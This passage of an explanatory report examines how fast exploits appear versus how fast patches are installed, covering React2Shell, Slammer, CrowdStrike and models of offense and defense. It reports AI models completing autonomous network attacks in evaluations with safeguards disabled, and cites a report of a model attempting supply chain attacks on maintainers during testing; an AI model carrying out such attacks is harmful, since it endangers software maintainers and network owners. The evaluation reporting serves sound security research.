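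However, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May were probably still unpatched in November, so under a strict 30-day limit it would have published many of them without a fix, saving attackers the trouble of finding them. Anthropic accepts that the shorter deadline may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or workaround where it can, to agree on a pace before sending one project many findings, and to allow more time for flaws that are hard to fix quickly. The new limits don't apply to OSS Scanner reports that no person has reviewed.

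### When the finder also controls the fix

A company that searches its own software can fix flaws without persuading an outside maintainer. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. That was over twice as many flaws as open-source projects had patched from all of Anthropic's reports.

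Other companies report similar increases. According to Anthropic's *glasswing initial update*, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems.

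These companies can pay engineers to review patches and order them to drop other work, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The high totals show that a well-staffed owner can fix many flaws. Outsiders cannot tell what share of the known flaws has been fixed, because the companies decide how much to reveal and Anthropic's ledger does not cover what its partners find in their own products.

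Anthropic also controls the machines that run its internal systems, so it can install a fix as soon as one is ready. Microsoft's customers run most copies of its software, so each of the October fixes still had to reach their machines.

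## How fast exploits appear and how fast fixes are installed

When a company like Microsoft publishes a fix, its customers can start installing it, and attackers can start studying it to find the flaw it corrects. A customer stays safe only if the installation finishes before an attacker arrives with a working exploit. Attackers have taken anywhere from minutes to a few days to produce one, while customers have taken from days to more than a year to install the fix.

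### What a patch tells an attacker

The fix for `read_name` was one line that rejects any message longer than 16 bytes. Anyone who compares the old and new versions will see from that line where the flaw was and which messages triggered it.

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) showed that a program could also work out an exploit from a patch. David Brumley's company later won the Cyber Grand Challenge. Programmers usually repair bad handling of input by adding a check, so the system compared the compiled program before and after the patch and listed the new checks. A constraint solver then looked for an input that would reach a new check and fail it. Since the old version lacked the check, that input would probably do harm there, and the system ran it to find out. For `read_name`, a 17-byte message would be enough.

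They tried this on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for every one. The quickest took 28 seconds and the slowest a little over six minutes, including the time to compare versions. For three of the five flaws, they knew of no public exploit. Five chosen examples don't give a success rate. The method also needed a patch that added a check, so it could not have used one that only enlarged a buffer, like the bad patch A for `read_name`.

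The security firm Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the "exploits" were not working attacks, and that the system automated only one of the many steps in building one. This is partly right. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made the old program behave unsafely, and three of their five results began as crashes, which would have passed as PoVs in 2025 but not in 2016. To take control through those three flaws, they had to launch the attack repeatedly until the program's memory happened to be laid out as the exploit expected. The other two needed no such work, since one read protected files on a web server and the other froze the whole machine.

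They worried most about how slowly patches spread. An earlier study of Windows Update had found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of machines, counted by internet address, to check for a new patch. An attacker among the first to download the patch could have an exploit within minutes and spend the rest of the day attacking machines that were still unpatched.

Brumley and colleagues discussed three remedies:

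- A vendor could bury the important change among many others.
- It could send out patches in encrypted form and publish the short key only after most machines had a copy.
- Machines could pass patches to one another, so that everybody got them at about the same time.

Encrypting patches would not help much with open-source software, because attackers can read the changed source code. Maintainers can instead hide a fix among other changes, as React's maintainers seem to have tried in 2025.

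### Attacks that begin before the fix

Some attackers exploit flaws before a patch exists. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were discovered because criminals were already exploiting them as zero-days. Even installing the patches as soon as they were released would not have protected the first victims of those flaws.

A third of the 2025 ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the criminals must have had private ones. Measuring attackers' speed by when exploits are published therefore underestimates it. The figures cover only flaws used for ransomware, which are hardly typical. The percentages may also change, because investigators often take months to link a flaw to ransomware.

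### What AI systems can do as attackers

Exploit building was the weak point of the 2016 machines. In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of exploit building, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model also found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder the tasks could have been before the model started to fail.

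The testing company Irregular used harder tasks, on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | 27% | 59% |

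The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. FrontierCyber also tests the discovery of unknown flaws. A published patch gives an attacker much of the information he would otherwise have to discover, so success rates would probably be higher for flaws with a published fix.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to the institute, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

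By December, two newer models had beaten a much harder network. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. Both Astra models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which counts 12 successes in 12 runs.

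The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave the models a head start. No defenders were active, which matters most for comparing the speed of attack and defense. The AI Security Institute had said earlier that its test networks in general lack defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. Five hours is long enough for an alert security team to notice an intruder and cut off access. The result is a good guide to what happens on the many networks that nobody monitors.

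### How quickly owners install fixes

The patch half-life, the time until half of the vulnerable machines are patched, is a convenient measure of how quickly owners install fixes. It can be very short when a flaw is famous and the owners have technical staff.

Durumeric and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular secure websites were vulnerable to Heartbleed when the flaw became public in April 2014. Two days later, their scans found 11% still vulnerable, so at least half of the affected sites, and perhaps as many as four fifths, had already fixed it. Patching leveled off after about two weeks, and almost two months after the disclosure about 3% of popular secure sites were still vulnerable. The researchers found no sign of attacks before the disclosure, but the first attempts came less than a day after it.

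Some of the remaining owners apparently didn't know their machines were vulnerable. When the researchers wrote to the operators of a large group of vulnerable machines, 39.5% of those they contacted patched, compared with 26.8% of a group they hadn't yet contacted.

Fixes reach ordinary computers more slowly. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa and colleagues tracked 1,593 flaws in ten common programs, such as browsers and document readers, using five years of records from 8.4 million machines. For the median flaw, it took 45 days to fix half of the vulnerable machines. When an exploit appeared, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable machines had the fix. Programs that updated themselves were fixed considerably faster.

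Nappa and colleagues also found that one flaw can need several patches on the same machine, because different programs carry copies of the same code. For 80 flaws in code shared by two programs, the median delay between the first program's patch and the second's was 11 days, and the longest was 118 days. A user who had updated one program could think the problem was solved but still be vulnerable through the other.

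In mid-2026, the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, was tracking nearly 10,000 exposed servers running Microsoft's document-sharing system, SharePoint. More than 800 of them, about 8%, lacked fixes for two flaws from that year, according to a news story collected in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*.

Other machines can't be patched in the ordinary way. Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) counts web servers running versions that Microsoft no longer normally supports. About 227,000 of them were past even the extended support period. If a repair system wrote a perfect patch for a new flaw in one of those within minutes, there would be no regular channel to deliver it, and the owner would have to replace the software.

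Hospital equipment falls in between, since patches often exist but the device has to keep running. A patient monitor, for example, can't be restarted during an operation. A US health official gave an average patching time of 491 days for health care. A few very old devices may account for much of that average, and it doesn't show how many machines were protected after a month. Still, drafting a patch in 45 minutes, as the 2025 finalists did on average, would hardly change it. A browser that downloads its own updates and installs them at the next restart avoids most of this delay.

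### React2Shell, hour by hour

React is a widely used library for building websites. In late 2025 a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, discovered a flaw in a part of React that runs on servers. It let an attacker run code on the server with a single web request and no password. The flaw, soon known as React2Shell, got the highest possible severity score, and several organizations recorded what happened next.

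Times in this table are in UTC. The hour of disclosure is estimated from Davidson's remark that a real exploit became public about 30 hours after disclosure.

| Time | Hours after disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 29 | | Davidson reports the flaw |
| December 1 | | React's developers have a fix |
| December 3, about 15:30 | 0 | They publish the fix and disclose the flaw |
| December 3 | Within hours | First attempted attacks |
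| December 4, by 21:30 | 30 | A working exploit is public |
| December 5, 00:25 | 33 | First exploit reaches a monitoring network in India |
| December 5, 06:52 | 39 | Intruders install software on a server in a Japanese case |
| December 5, by 15:00 | 48 | The US government lists the flaw as exploited |
| December 7, 13:15 | 94 | A user's report reveals the break-in on that server |

#### The fix

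The developers responded quickly. According to React (2025), Meta's security staff confirmed the report the day after it arrived, and the developers had a fix a day later. The team then spent about two days testing it with hosting companies and other projects and preparing temporary protections. An AI system that wrote the patch in under an hour might have shortened the four-day process by about a day.

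The published patch was about 700 lines long and mixed the repair with unrelated changes. The security company Miggo believes the developers did this to hide the flaw. Hiding a flaw this way is the first of the remedies from 2008. It may have delayed attackers, since Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, also puts the first real public exploit at about 30 hours. But the flaw was intricate, and attackers might have needed that long anyway. The extra changes also confused defenders, including Miggo's own researchers.

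#### The first attacks

Accounts of the first React2Shell attacks seem to conflict. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports attempts within hours of the disclosure, and Amazon saw attempts by groups linked to China just as early. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports none until 33 hours after the disclosure. That study monitored 635 internet addresses with no real machines behind them, so any visitor was probably scanning blindly.

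The most likely explanation is that most of the early attempts could not have worked. VulnCheck, which reviews published exploits by hand, describes the first wave as almost entirely useless AI-generated code. Then, on the afternoon of December 4, one person posted an exploit that worked. Singh and colleagues counted only traffic with three features of a genuine attack, and they first saw it about three hours after security companies confirmed the public exploit. A skilled group could still have had a private exploit earlier. Cloudflare saw the early groups choosing targets from search services that list internet-facing machines, so those groups had no reason to contact the empty addresses.

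The language models in use in December 2025 therefore gave attackers little help on the first day. A model as good at building exploits as GPT-6 Astra might have cut the 30 hours considerably.

Once the exploit was public, using it took almost no skill. The first machine Singh and colleagues saw, in the Netherlands, contacted all 635 addresses and made more than 212,000 connections to them by the end of the month. VulnCheck had approved 128 exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub by noon on December 10, and rejected 127. The security company CrowdSec saw the number of attacking addresses rise from hundreds to over 10,000 within days.

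Some of the largest figures overstate the number of attacks. Cloudflare's filters matched 582 million requests between December 3 and 11, but several of the most common senders identified themselves as security teams' scanning tools. Many of those requests probably came from people trying to find and protect vulnerable servers.

#### One server

*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by JPCERT/CC, Japan's center for coordinating responses to computer attacks, describes attacks on one victim's server. About 39 hours after the vulnerability was disclosed, the first intruder installed a program that mines cryptocurrency. Over the next two days, intruders added another miner, a back door, a tool for remote access and a program for controlling the machine from elsewhere. The logs showed suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses.

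The owner noticed none of this. Then somebody replaced the website with a warning, in four languages, that it had the React flaw and needed patching immediately. A user saw the warning and reported it 54 hours after the first miner arrived.

By then a patch was no longer enough, because it would have fixed the flaw but left the intruders' programs running. JPCERT/CC advises owners to check for an existing break-in whenever they patch a flaw that attackers are already using. A server patched on the fifth day may therefore show as patched in a scan while an intruder still controls it.

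#### How many servers stayed vulnerable

Shadowserver's counts of vulnerable internet addresses appeared in several news reports:

| Date | Days after disclosure | Vulnerable addresses |
|---|---|---|
| December 6 | 3 | 77,000 |
| December 8 | 5 | 165,000 |
| About December 12 | 9 | 137,000 |
| December 31 | 28 | 90,300 |

The first figure comes from Cyber Daily. The number more than doubled in two days, almost certainly because Shadowserver got better at detecting the flaw. CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims* reports the second figure and says the problem was much larger than people had thought. The later figures come from daily.dev's *React2Shell Exploitation Escalates into Large-Scale Global Attacks, Forcing Emergency Mitigation* and Briefly's *RondoDox Botnet Exploits Critical React2Shell Flaw to Hijack IoT Devices*.

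From December 8 to December 31 the count fell by 45%, a half-life of about 26 days. The decline slowed from over 4% a day at first to about 2% a day after December 12, much as it had with Heartbleed.

These counts don't show what share of affected servers remained vulnerable, because nobody knows how many there were at the start. The cloud security company Wiz estimated that half were still unpatched about a week after the disclosure. If that also held for the servers Shadowserver could see, about 300,000 of them were originally vulnerable, and roughly 30% still were at the end of the month. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two sources. There is no count for the first day, but the share still vulnerable must have been well over half.

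Kelly Shortridge of the internet company Fastly told CyberScoop that some firms were surprised to find themselves vulnerable, and that security teams reacted unevenly. React's code came bundled inside other website-building tools, such as Next.js, so a site's owner might have installed it without knowing. Nappa and colleagues had described this problem of shared code ten years earlier.

Testing for the flaw was also difficult at first. The security company Rapid7 released a check for its customers on December 4, but it could only identify servers that might be vulnerable. Rapid7 released a proper remote test on December 5, when attackers were already using the working exploit.

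Patching takes time even in an emergency. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, first gave federal agencies until December 26 to patch, then moved the deadline up to December 12, which was still eight days after the working exploit appeared. By the time CyberScoop reported the change, attackers had already hit more than 50 organizations.

#### Filters and second patches

Owners had some protection while they waited. Hosting companies blocked known attacks before they reached customers' servers. Cloudflare turned on a filter for this by default, even for customers on free plans, which protected many sites without anyone installing a patch. Cloudflare still told owners to patch, because attackers keep looking for variations that a filter will miss.

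Speed had a downside here, as it did in 2016. The Stack reports that Cloudflare accidentally took down its own services while rushing out protection. A mistake at a company that carries traffic for millions of sites can affect all of them, not just one site as a faulty patch to a single website would.

React (2025) announced on December 11 that researchers trying to get around the first patch had found two more flaws nearby. One could freeze a server and the other could expose its source code. The first patch still stopped attackers from taking over a server, but everyone who had installed it had to update again, and the first repair for the freezing flaw turned out to be incomplete.

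#### The months afterwards

The attacks remained frequent as the number of targets fell. Decipher's *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (2026) reports that the monitoring company GreyNoise recorded 8.1 million attack sessions in about the first month and was still seeing 300,000 to 400,000 a day in early January. One criminal group added React2Shell to a campaign that had been automatically hijacking web servers and household devices every hour since July.

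Automated attacks like these take so little effort that they remain worthwhile even when most servers are patched. In April 2026, four months after the fix, attackers using React2Shell broke into 766 servers within 24 hours and stole passwords and cloud access keys, according to Cisco researchers cited in VPN Central's *React2Shell attacks hit 766 Next.js hosts in 24 hours*.

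## Could fixes be installed everywhere at machine speed?

React's developers had a fix for React2Shell within days, yet attackers were still breaking into unpatched servers four months later. A short formula relates the number of machines an exploit can reach to how soon the exploit appears and how quickly owners install the fix.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose a fix and the flaw it repairs become public at the same moment. From then on, half of the machines that are still vulnerable install the fix in each period of length *h*, the patch half-life. If an exploit arrives after a time *t*, the share of machines still exposed is

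```
exposed share = 2^(−t/h)
```

For a million vulnerable machines, the numbers still exposed are:

| Patch half-life | Exploit after 6 minutes | After 1 day | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 999,900 | 977,000 | 851,000 |
| 1 day | 997,000 | 500,000 | 7,800 |
| 6 hours | 989,000 | 62,500 | 0 |

In the 2008 experiment on Microsoft's patches, the slowest automatic exploit took roughly six minutes. Even if half of the remaining vulnerable machines were patched every six hours, only about 1% would be protected by then. If the exploit took a day, patching would need a half-life of about 3.6 hours to leave just 1% of the machines exposed.

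Real patching also tends to slow once the more careful owners have finished, as it did with Heartbleed and React2Shell, so the formula overstates patching in the later weeks.

### When writing the patch faster helps

The formula counts time from the patch's release, so it leaves out the time needed to write the patch. If developers write a patch in 45 minutes instead of two weeks and publish it together with the flaw, 977,000 of the million machines are still exposed a day later, assuming a 30-day half-life.

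Faster writing does help before release. While a flaw is secret, every day spent on the patch is another day in which an attacker might find the flaw independently. If attackers are already using it, every machine is exposed until the patch is ready. The average machine is then exposed for

```
writing time + 1.44 × h
```

Suppose a patch takes ten days to write. If installation has a 30-day half-life, the average exposure is about 53 days, and writing the patch instantly would cut it to 43, a 19% reduction. With a six-hour half-life, writing it instantly would cut the average from a little over ten days to about nine hours, a 97% reduction. Automatic patch writing is therefore most valuable for software that already updates itself quickly.

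Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, reached a similar conclusion using measured delays. They combined the time developers take to write patches, the time attackers take to write exploits, and a patch half-life of about 100 days. About half of the flaws in their data had an exploit within 50 days. In the technical version, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), Lohn and Jackson calculate that the share of machines open to a working exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. They then changed one delay at a time:

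| Change | Peak share exposed | Share exposed on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches written instantly | 13% lower | 20% lower |
| Patches installed five times as fast | 25% lower | About 75% lower |
| Exploits written instantly | All machines, at the start | 60% higher |
| Patches and exploits both written instantly | All machines, at the start | 30% higher |

The paper describes the effect of faster installation on day 100 as a decrease of 400%, which must mean a fourfold decrease, since a decrease can't exceed 100%. The calculation covers only the roughly one in five flaws that became public before a patch existed. For the rest, writing the patch faster would matter even less after disclosure.

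The last row, in which machines write both patches and exploits instantly, is the most relevant to the two DARPA contests. Defenders end up worse off in it than they were in 2022, because installation is as slow as before. A 50-day wait for an exploit already looks long compared with the 30 hours for React2Shell, so the rows with instant exploits are probably closer to present conditions than the baseline.

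### How fast machines can take an update

Some of the delay comes from the update system. In *Planet Scale Software Updates*, Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues studied Windows Update in the mid-2000s, using records from about 300 million computers. Each computer checked for updates every 18 to 22 hours. Even a computer that was always on, with an owner who never objected to updates, would therefore take about ten hours, on average, to detect a new patch.

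Eighty percent of the addresses were seen within a day, which would imply a half-life of about ten hours if every machine had installed the patch as soon as it requested it. More than 90% of the users in the study had all the security patches, so automatic updating worked well for those who used it.

Only about 20% of the machines were always online, which limits how many an instant update system could have reached. That limit matters less because a computer can't be attacked over the network while it is switched off. Windows checked for overdue updates five to ten minutes after a computer started, so these machines were mostly at risk during those few minutes. That would be a small risk against most attackers, but some attacks spread in much less time.

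### Slammer

A worm is a program that copies itself from one vulnerable machine to the next without human help. Slammer, which began spreading on January 25, 2003, exploited a buffer overflow much like the one in `read_name`, in Microsoft's database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected addresses and thought the true number was higher.

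Slammer was so fast because it fit into one small network packet. An infected machine sent copies to random addresses without waiting for an answer, at an average of about 4,000 a second early on. According to the group's first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but the worm slowed down because its own traffic clogged the network. It carried no instructions to do damage, but the congestion put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights.

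Microsoft had already released a patch when the flaw became public in July 2002, six months before the attack. The 2016 machines patched a copy of this flaw in minutes, but even writing the original patch in seconds would not have changed the attack.

Network operators responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many were blocking all traffic to the port Slammer used, which few other programs needed. This relieved the congestion, but the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine before the first filters went in. Moore and colleagues concluded that defense against such worms had to be automatic.

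### Racing a worm with patches

In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) asked whether automatic patching could outpace a worm. In their model, dedicated servers pass an alert to one another, and each alerted server filters the worm's traffic and sends patches to the machines near it. The number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate.

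A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a worm doubles every *d* seconds while targets are plentiful, patching starts at the same moment as the worm, and infected machines keep attacking. Each patch half-life *h* halves the number of targets, so the worm slows down and eventually stalls. The outcome is

```
infected at the end ≈ infected at the start × e^(h/d)
```

For a worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds and starts from ten machines, a patch half-life of 39 seconds limits infections to about 1,000. A half-life of one minute allows about 11,600, and at two minutes the worm infects practically everything. The 2001 worm Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, so a half-life of just under three hours would have limited it to about 1,000 infections. Windows Update's half-life of about ten hours would have been too slow even for Code Red, unless owners had installed the patch before the worm appeared.

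Slowing the worm helps as much as speeding up the patch, because the outcome depends only on the ratio of their speeds. Vojnovic and Ganesh therefore judged automatic patching feasible if something limits how fast infected machines can scan for new victims. They also found that the required patching rate rises only logarithmically with the number of servers, so a large network is not much harder to protect than a small one.

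A fixed set of servers can't hand out patches fast enough to contain a worm that has time to grow. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant modeled a worm like Code Red with 360,000 possible victims. Even when each server handed out patches 300 times as fast as an infected machine could spread the worm, about 200,000 machines were infected within seven hours. Cleaning them all took about 25 hours.

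They then let every patched machine pass the patch on to others, so the number of machines distributing it grew exponentially, just as the worm did. When patches spread only twice as fast as the worm, infections peaked at around 1,000 and the outbreak ended in about five hours.

Shakkottai and Srikant assume that a patch is ready while few machines are infected, that every machine has subscribed to it, and that infected machines can still install it. They also assume that downloading a patch means installing it. In real organizations, much of the patch half-life comes from owners testing a patch, waiting for a quiet weekend to install it or never hearing about it, so a faster network would save little time.

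One proposal is to patch the machines of reluctant owners without their consent, using a "benevolent" worm that enters through the flaw and then installs the patch. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier says this idea returns every few years because it turns the social problem of persuading people into a technical one. He rejects it for that reason, since it forces changes on people who have not agreed to them. Breaking into somebody else's machine is also a crime in most countries, and a mistake in the worm could damage every machine it reached.

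### Vigilante

Vigilante, a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, avoided the wait for a patch by spreading filters instead. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005), in *Vigilante*, designed it to work as follows:

1. **Detect.** Some machines run the vulnerable software with extra checks that track every byte received from the network. If such bytes are about to decide what the program does next, the machine treats this as an attack.
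2. **Raise an alert.** The detector packages the attacker's messages with a note of which bytes took control. The alert is in effect a PoV, and the one for Slammer was 457 bytes long.
3. **Spread it.** Machines pass the alert through a network of well-protected servers.
4. **Verify.** Each receiving machine replays the attack against an isolated copy of its own software. If the attack fails there, the machine drops the alert.
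5. **Filter.** The machine works out which conditions on the message led to the takeover, and blocks messages that meet them.

For Slammer, the detector produced an alert in 18 milliseconds, another machine verified it in 10, and generating a filter took 24. For Code Red, the same steps took several seconds in total. The Slammer filter checked that the first byte was 4 and that every later byte, up to the position that would overwrite the return address, was nonzero. It blocked every variation of the attack and no legitimate traffic. The filters used at most about 2% of the processor.

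Costa and colleagues then simulated a network of 500,000 machines. Once the worm hit a detector, the alert reached almost all vulnerable machines in about 2.5 seconds. With one in every 1,000 susceptible machines acting as a detector, fewer than 5% of the vulnerable ones became infected, even when infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts. Protection weakened when the simulated worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer or started from 10,000 machines at once.

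These results show that a defense can be fast enough to counter a worm if no person has to approve anything. Skipping approval is reasonable because the machine can check that the attack works, so its owner doesn't need to trust whoever sent the alert. Nobody has a comparable check for a patch, since replaying an attack can show that the patch stops that attack, but not that the patch is correct. The filter also leaves the program unchanged, so the owner can remove it later without reinstalling anything.

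However, the large-scale results come from simulation, and Costa and colleagues tested chains of at most five real machines. Their filters for Code Red and for Blaster, a third worm, missed some possible variations. Vigilante also works only if an attack reaches a detector early. A worm that scans at random will reach one early, but attackers who choose their targets in advance, as the first groups to try React2Shell did, may not.

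### The CrowdStrike failure

The security company CrowdStrike accidentally showed how fast an update can reach customers' computers. Its Falcon program watches those computers for signs of attack and regularly downloads small files that specify what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one of these files for Windows at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. The file made Falcon read memory out of bounds, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, after 78 minutes.

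The Stack reports that by then the file had disabled more than 8.5 million machines. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute, and the total is over 100 times the number of machines Slammer is known to have infected.

Withdrawing the file prevented further crashes but did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many of them crashed again before they could download a fix, so somebody had to start each one in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Customers restored many systems within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by July 29, the number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online was about 99% of its level the week before the failure. That figure includes machines that never crashed, so recovery among those that did was probably a little less complete.

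Repairing the damage took more than ten days, about 200 times as long as the 78 minutes it took to cause it. Software could deliver the bad file to millions of machines at once, but people had to reach the machines one by one to repair them.

The failure is good evidence that machine-speed installation is already possible where owners have agreed to it in advance. CrowdStrike's customers had let the company send these files without asking each time, because new attacks appear too quickly for customers to review each file. The failure also shows what can happen when automatic checks are the only safeguard. The Stack reports that CrowdStrike had relied on a program called a content validator to approve the files, instead of first testing them on working machines.

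A faulty patch could do the same harm as the CrowdStrike fault, and patches are riskier in some ways because they change the program itself. But the CrowdStrike fault was unusually easy to notice, and a patch that leaves the vulnerability open is harder to detect.

### Staged rollout

Afterwards, CrowdStrike promised more testing, more customer control over when updates arrive, and staged rollouts. In a staged rollout, the vendor sends an update to a small share of machines, watches for problems, and then releases it to more machines in steps.

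Suppose a vendor can update a million machines almost instantly. It could send a fix to all of them at once, or to 1% for the first hour, 10% until the sixth hour, and then the rest. Assume that a bad update breaks every machine it reaches and that the vendor notices within the first hour.

| | All at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines broken by a bad update | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Still exposed if an exploit arrives after 30 minutes | 0 | 990,000 |
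| Still exposed if it arrives after 3 hours | 0 | 900,000 |
| Still exposed if it arrives after 1 day | 0 | 0 |

Staging the update loses no protection in this example if the exploit takes a day, but loses nearly all of it if the exploit takes half an hour. If a broken machine is as bad as a hacked one, and attackers reach every exposed machine, staging is better whenever the update is more likely to be bad than an exploit is to appear within the first six hours. For most past flaws, this clearly favored staging, but the choice becomes harder as exploits get faster. If attackers are already using a flaw, the case for sending the fix to everyone at once is much stronger, provided the vendor has good reason to trust the patch.

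Whether a faulty fix does more harm than a delayed one depends on the machine. A home computer that crashes is a nuisance, but a crashed patient monitor may be more dangerous than an unpatched one on a closed hospital network. A vendor could therefore send a fix to browsers in minutes and to medical devices over weeks. The small group of machines that gets the fix first also has to resemble the rest. If none of them has a particular piece of old equipment, the vendor will discover a conflict with that equipment only when the update reaches everybody.

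The first stage also gives attackers a copy of the patch to study. Sending everyone an encrypted patch, one of the remedies proposed in 2008, shortens the download but does not prevent this, because the first-stage machines must decrypt and run the patch to test it.

Staging catches only faults that show up quickly. A patch that made `read_name` reject ordinary names would bring complaints during the first stages, but one that left the overflow open would pass every stage. Vendors would need to attack the patch before release to find that kind of fault, which delays the fix further.

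A filter can protect a site until the fix is installed, as filters did for many sites after the React2Shell disclosure. But filters need testing too, as Cloudflare's outage showed.

### Who gains when both sides automate?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that more effort on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender. In their model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, with neither number above *N*. The attacker is left with the flaws that the defender missed:

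```
usable zero-days = A × (N − D) / N
```

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days, because the two sides will usually have found different ones. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, and falls to zero if each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this last effect saturation, and compare it to a wall that covers a whole border instead of half.

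They assume that nobody adds new flaws, that the two searches are independent, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left. They also conclude that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. That may already be happening, since Anthropic cited more frequent rediscovery of the same bugs as a reason for shortening its deadlines.

The model also counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the argument to organizations that lag behind in technology, states the condition more fully, as a flaw the defender has "identified and fixed." Installation delays can be added to the model. If a share *u* of machines lacks the fixes at any given time, the number of flaws the attacker can use on an average machine is

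```
usable flaws = A × (1 − (1 − u) × D / N)
```

For a program with ten flaws, the results are:

| Flaws found by each side | Usable if everyone installs fixes at once | Usable if half the machines lack them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

In the right-hand column, the attacker keeps gaining as both sides search harder, which happens whenever at least half of the machines lack the fixes. The late advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe predict for defenders therefore depends on installation keeping up with discovery. Even this version overstates the defender's prospects, because it ignores what attackers learn from published patches.

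Lohn and Jackson question saturation itself. They describe the rate at which a searcher finds new flaws as

```
flaws found per week = C × t^(−α)
```

where *t* is the number of weeks spent searching, *C* sets the initial rate, and *α* sets how quickly the search dries up. If *α* is above 1, the total has a limit. If it is below 1, the searcher keeps finding flaws indefinitely, at least until the program runs out of them. They use an *α* of 3 for basic fuzzing and about 0.4 for people taking part in bug bounty programs.

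At the estimated starting rates, the fuzzer finds about 43 flaws in total, nearly all within ten weeks. Human searchers find about 97 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years. A faster fuzzer helps defenders because they can find and fix every flaw within its reach before release. Speeding up the kind of search that humans do may cause harm, because it keeps finding flaws after the software is in use, and owners then have to install a patch for each one.

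Language models seem closer to the human pattern, since they find flaws that fuzzing misses. Anthropic's list of candidates grew by nearly 12,000 in eight weeks of autumn 2026, with no obvious sign of running out. But this is weak evidence about *α*, because the models were searching hundreds of projects and may have moved on to new ones. A better test would be a project that good tools have searched for years.

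The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run if they can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Lohn and Jackson doubt that a creative searcher will reach that point soon. Both pairs would favor searching code before release.

DARPA's officials were more hopeful, but their aim of near-instant patching would determine whether defenders outpace attackers only if writing patches were the slowest step. That is a fair assumption for a company that finds flaws in its own cloud service and can update it immediately, but it is badly wrong for hospital devices and unsupported web servers.

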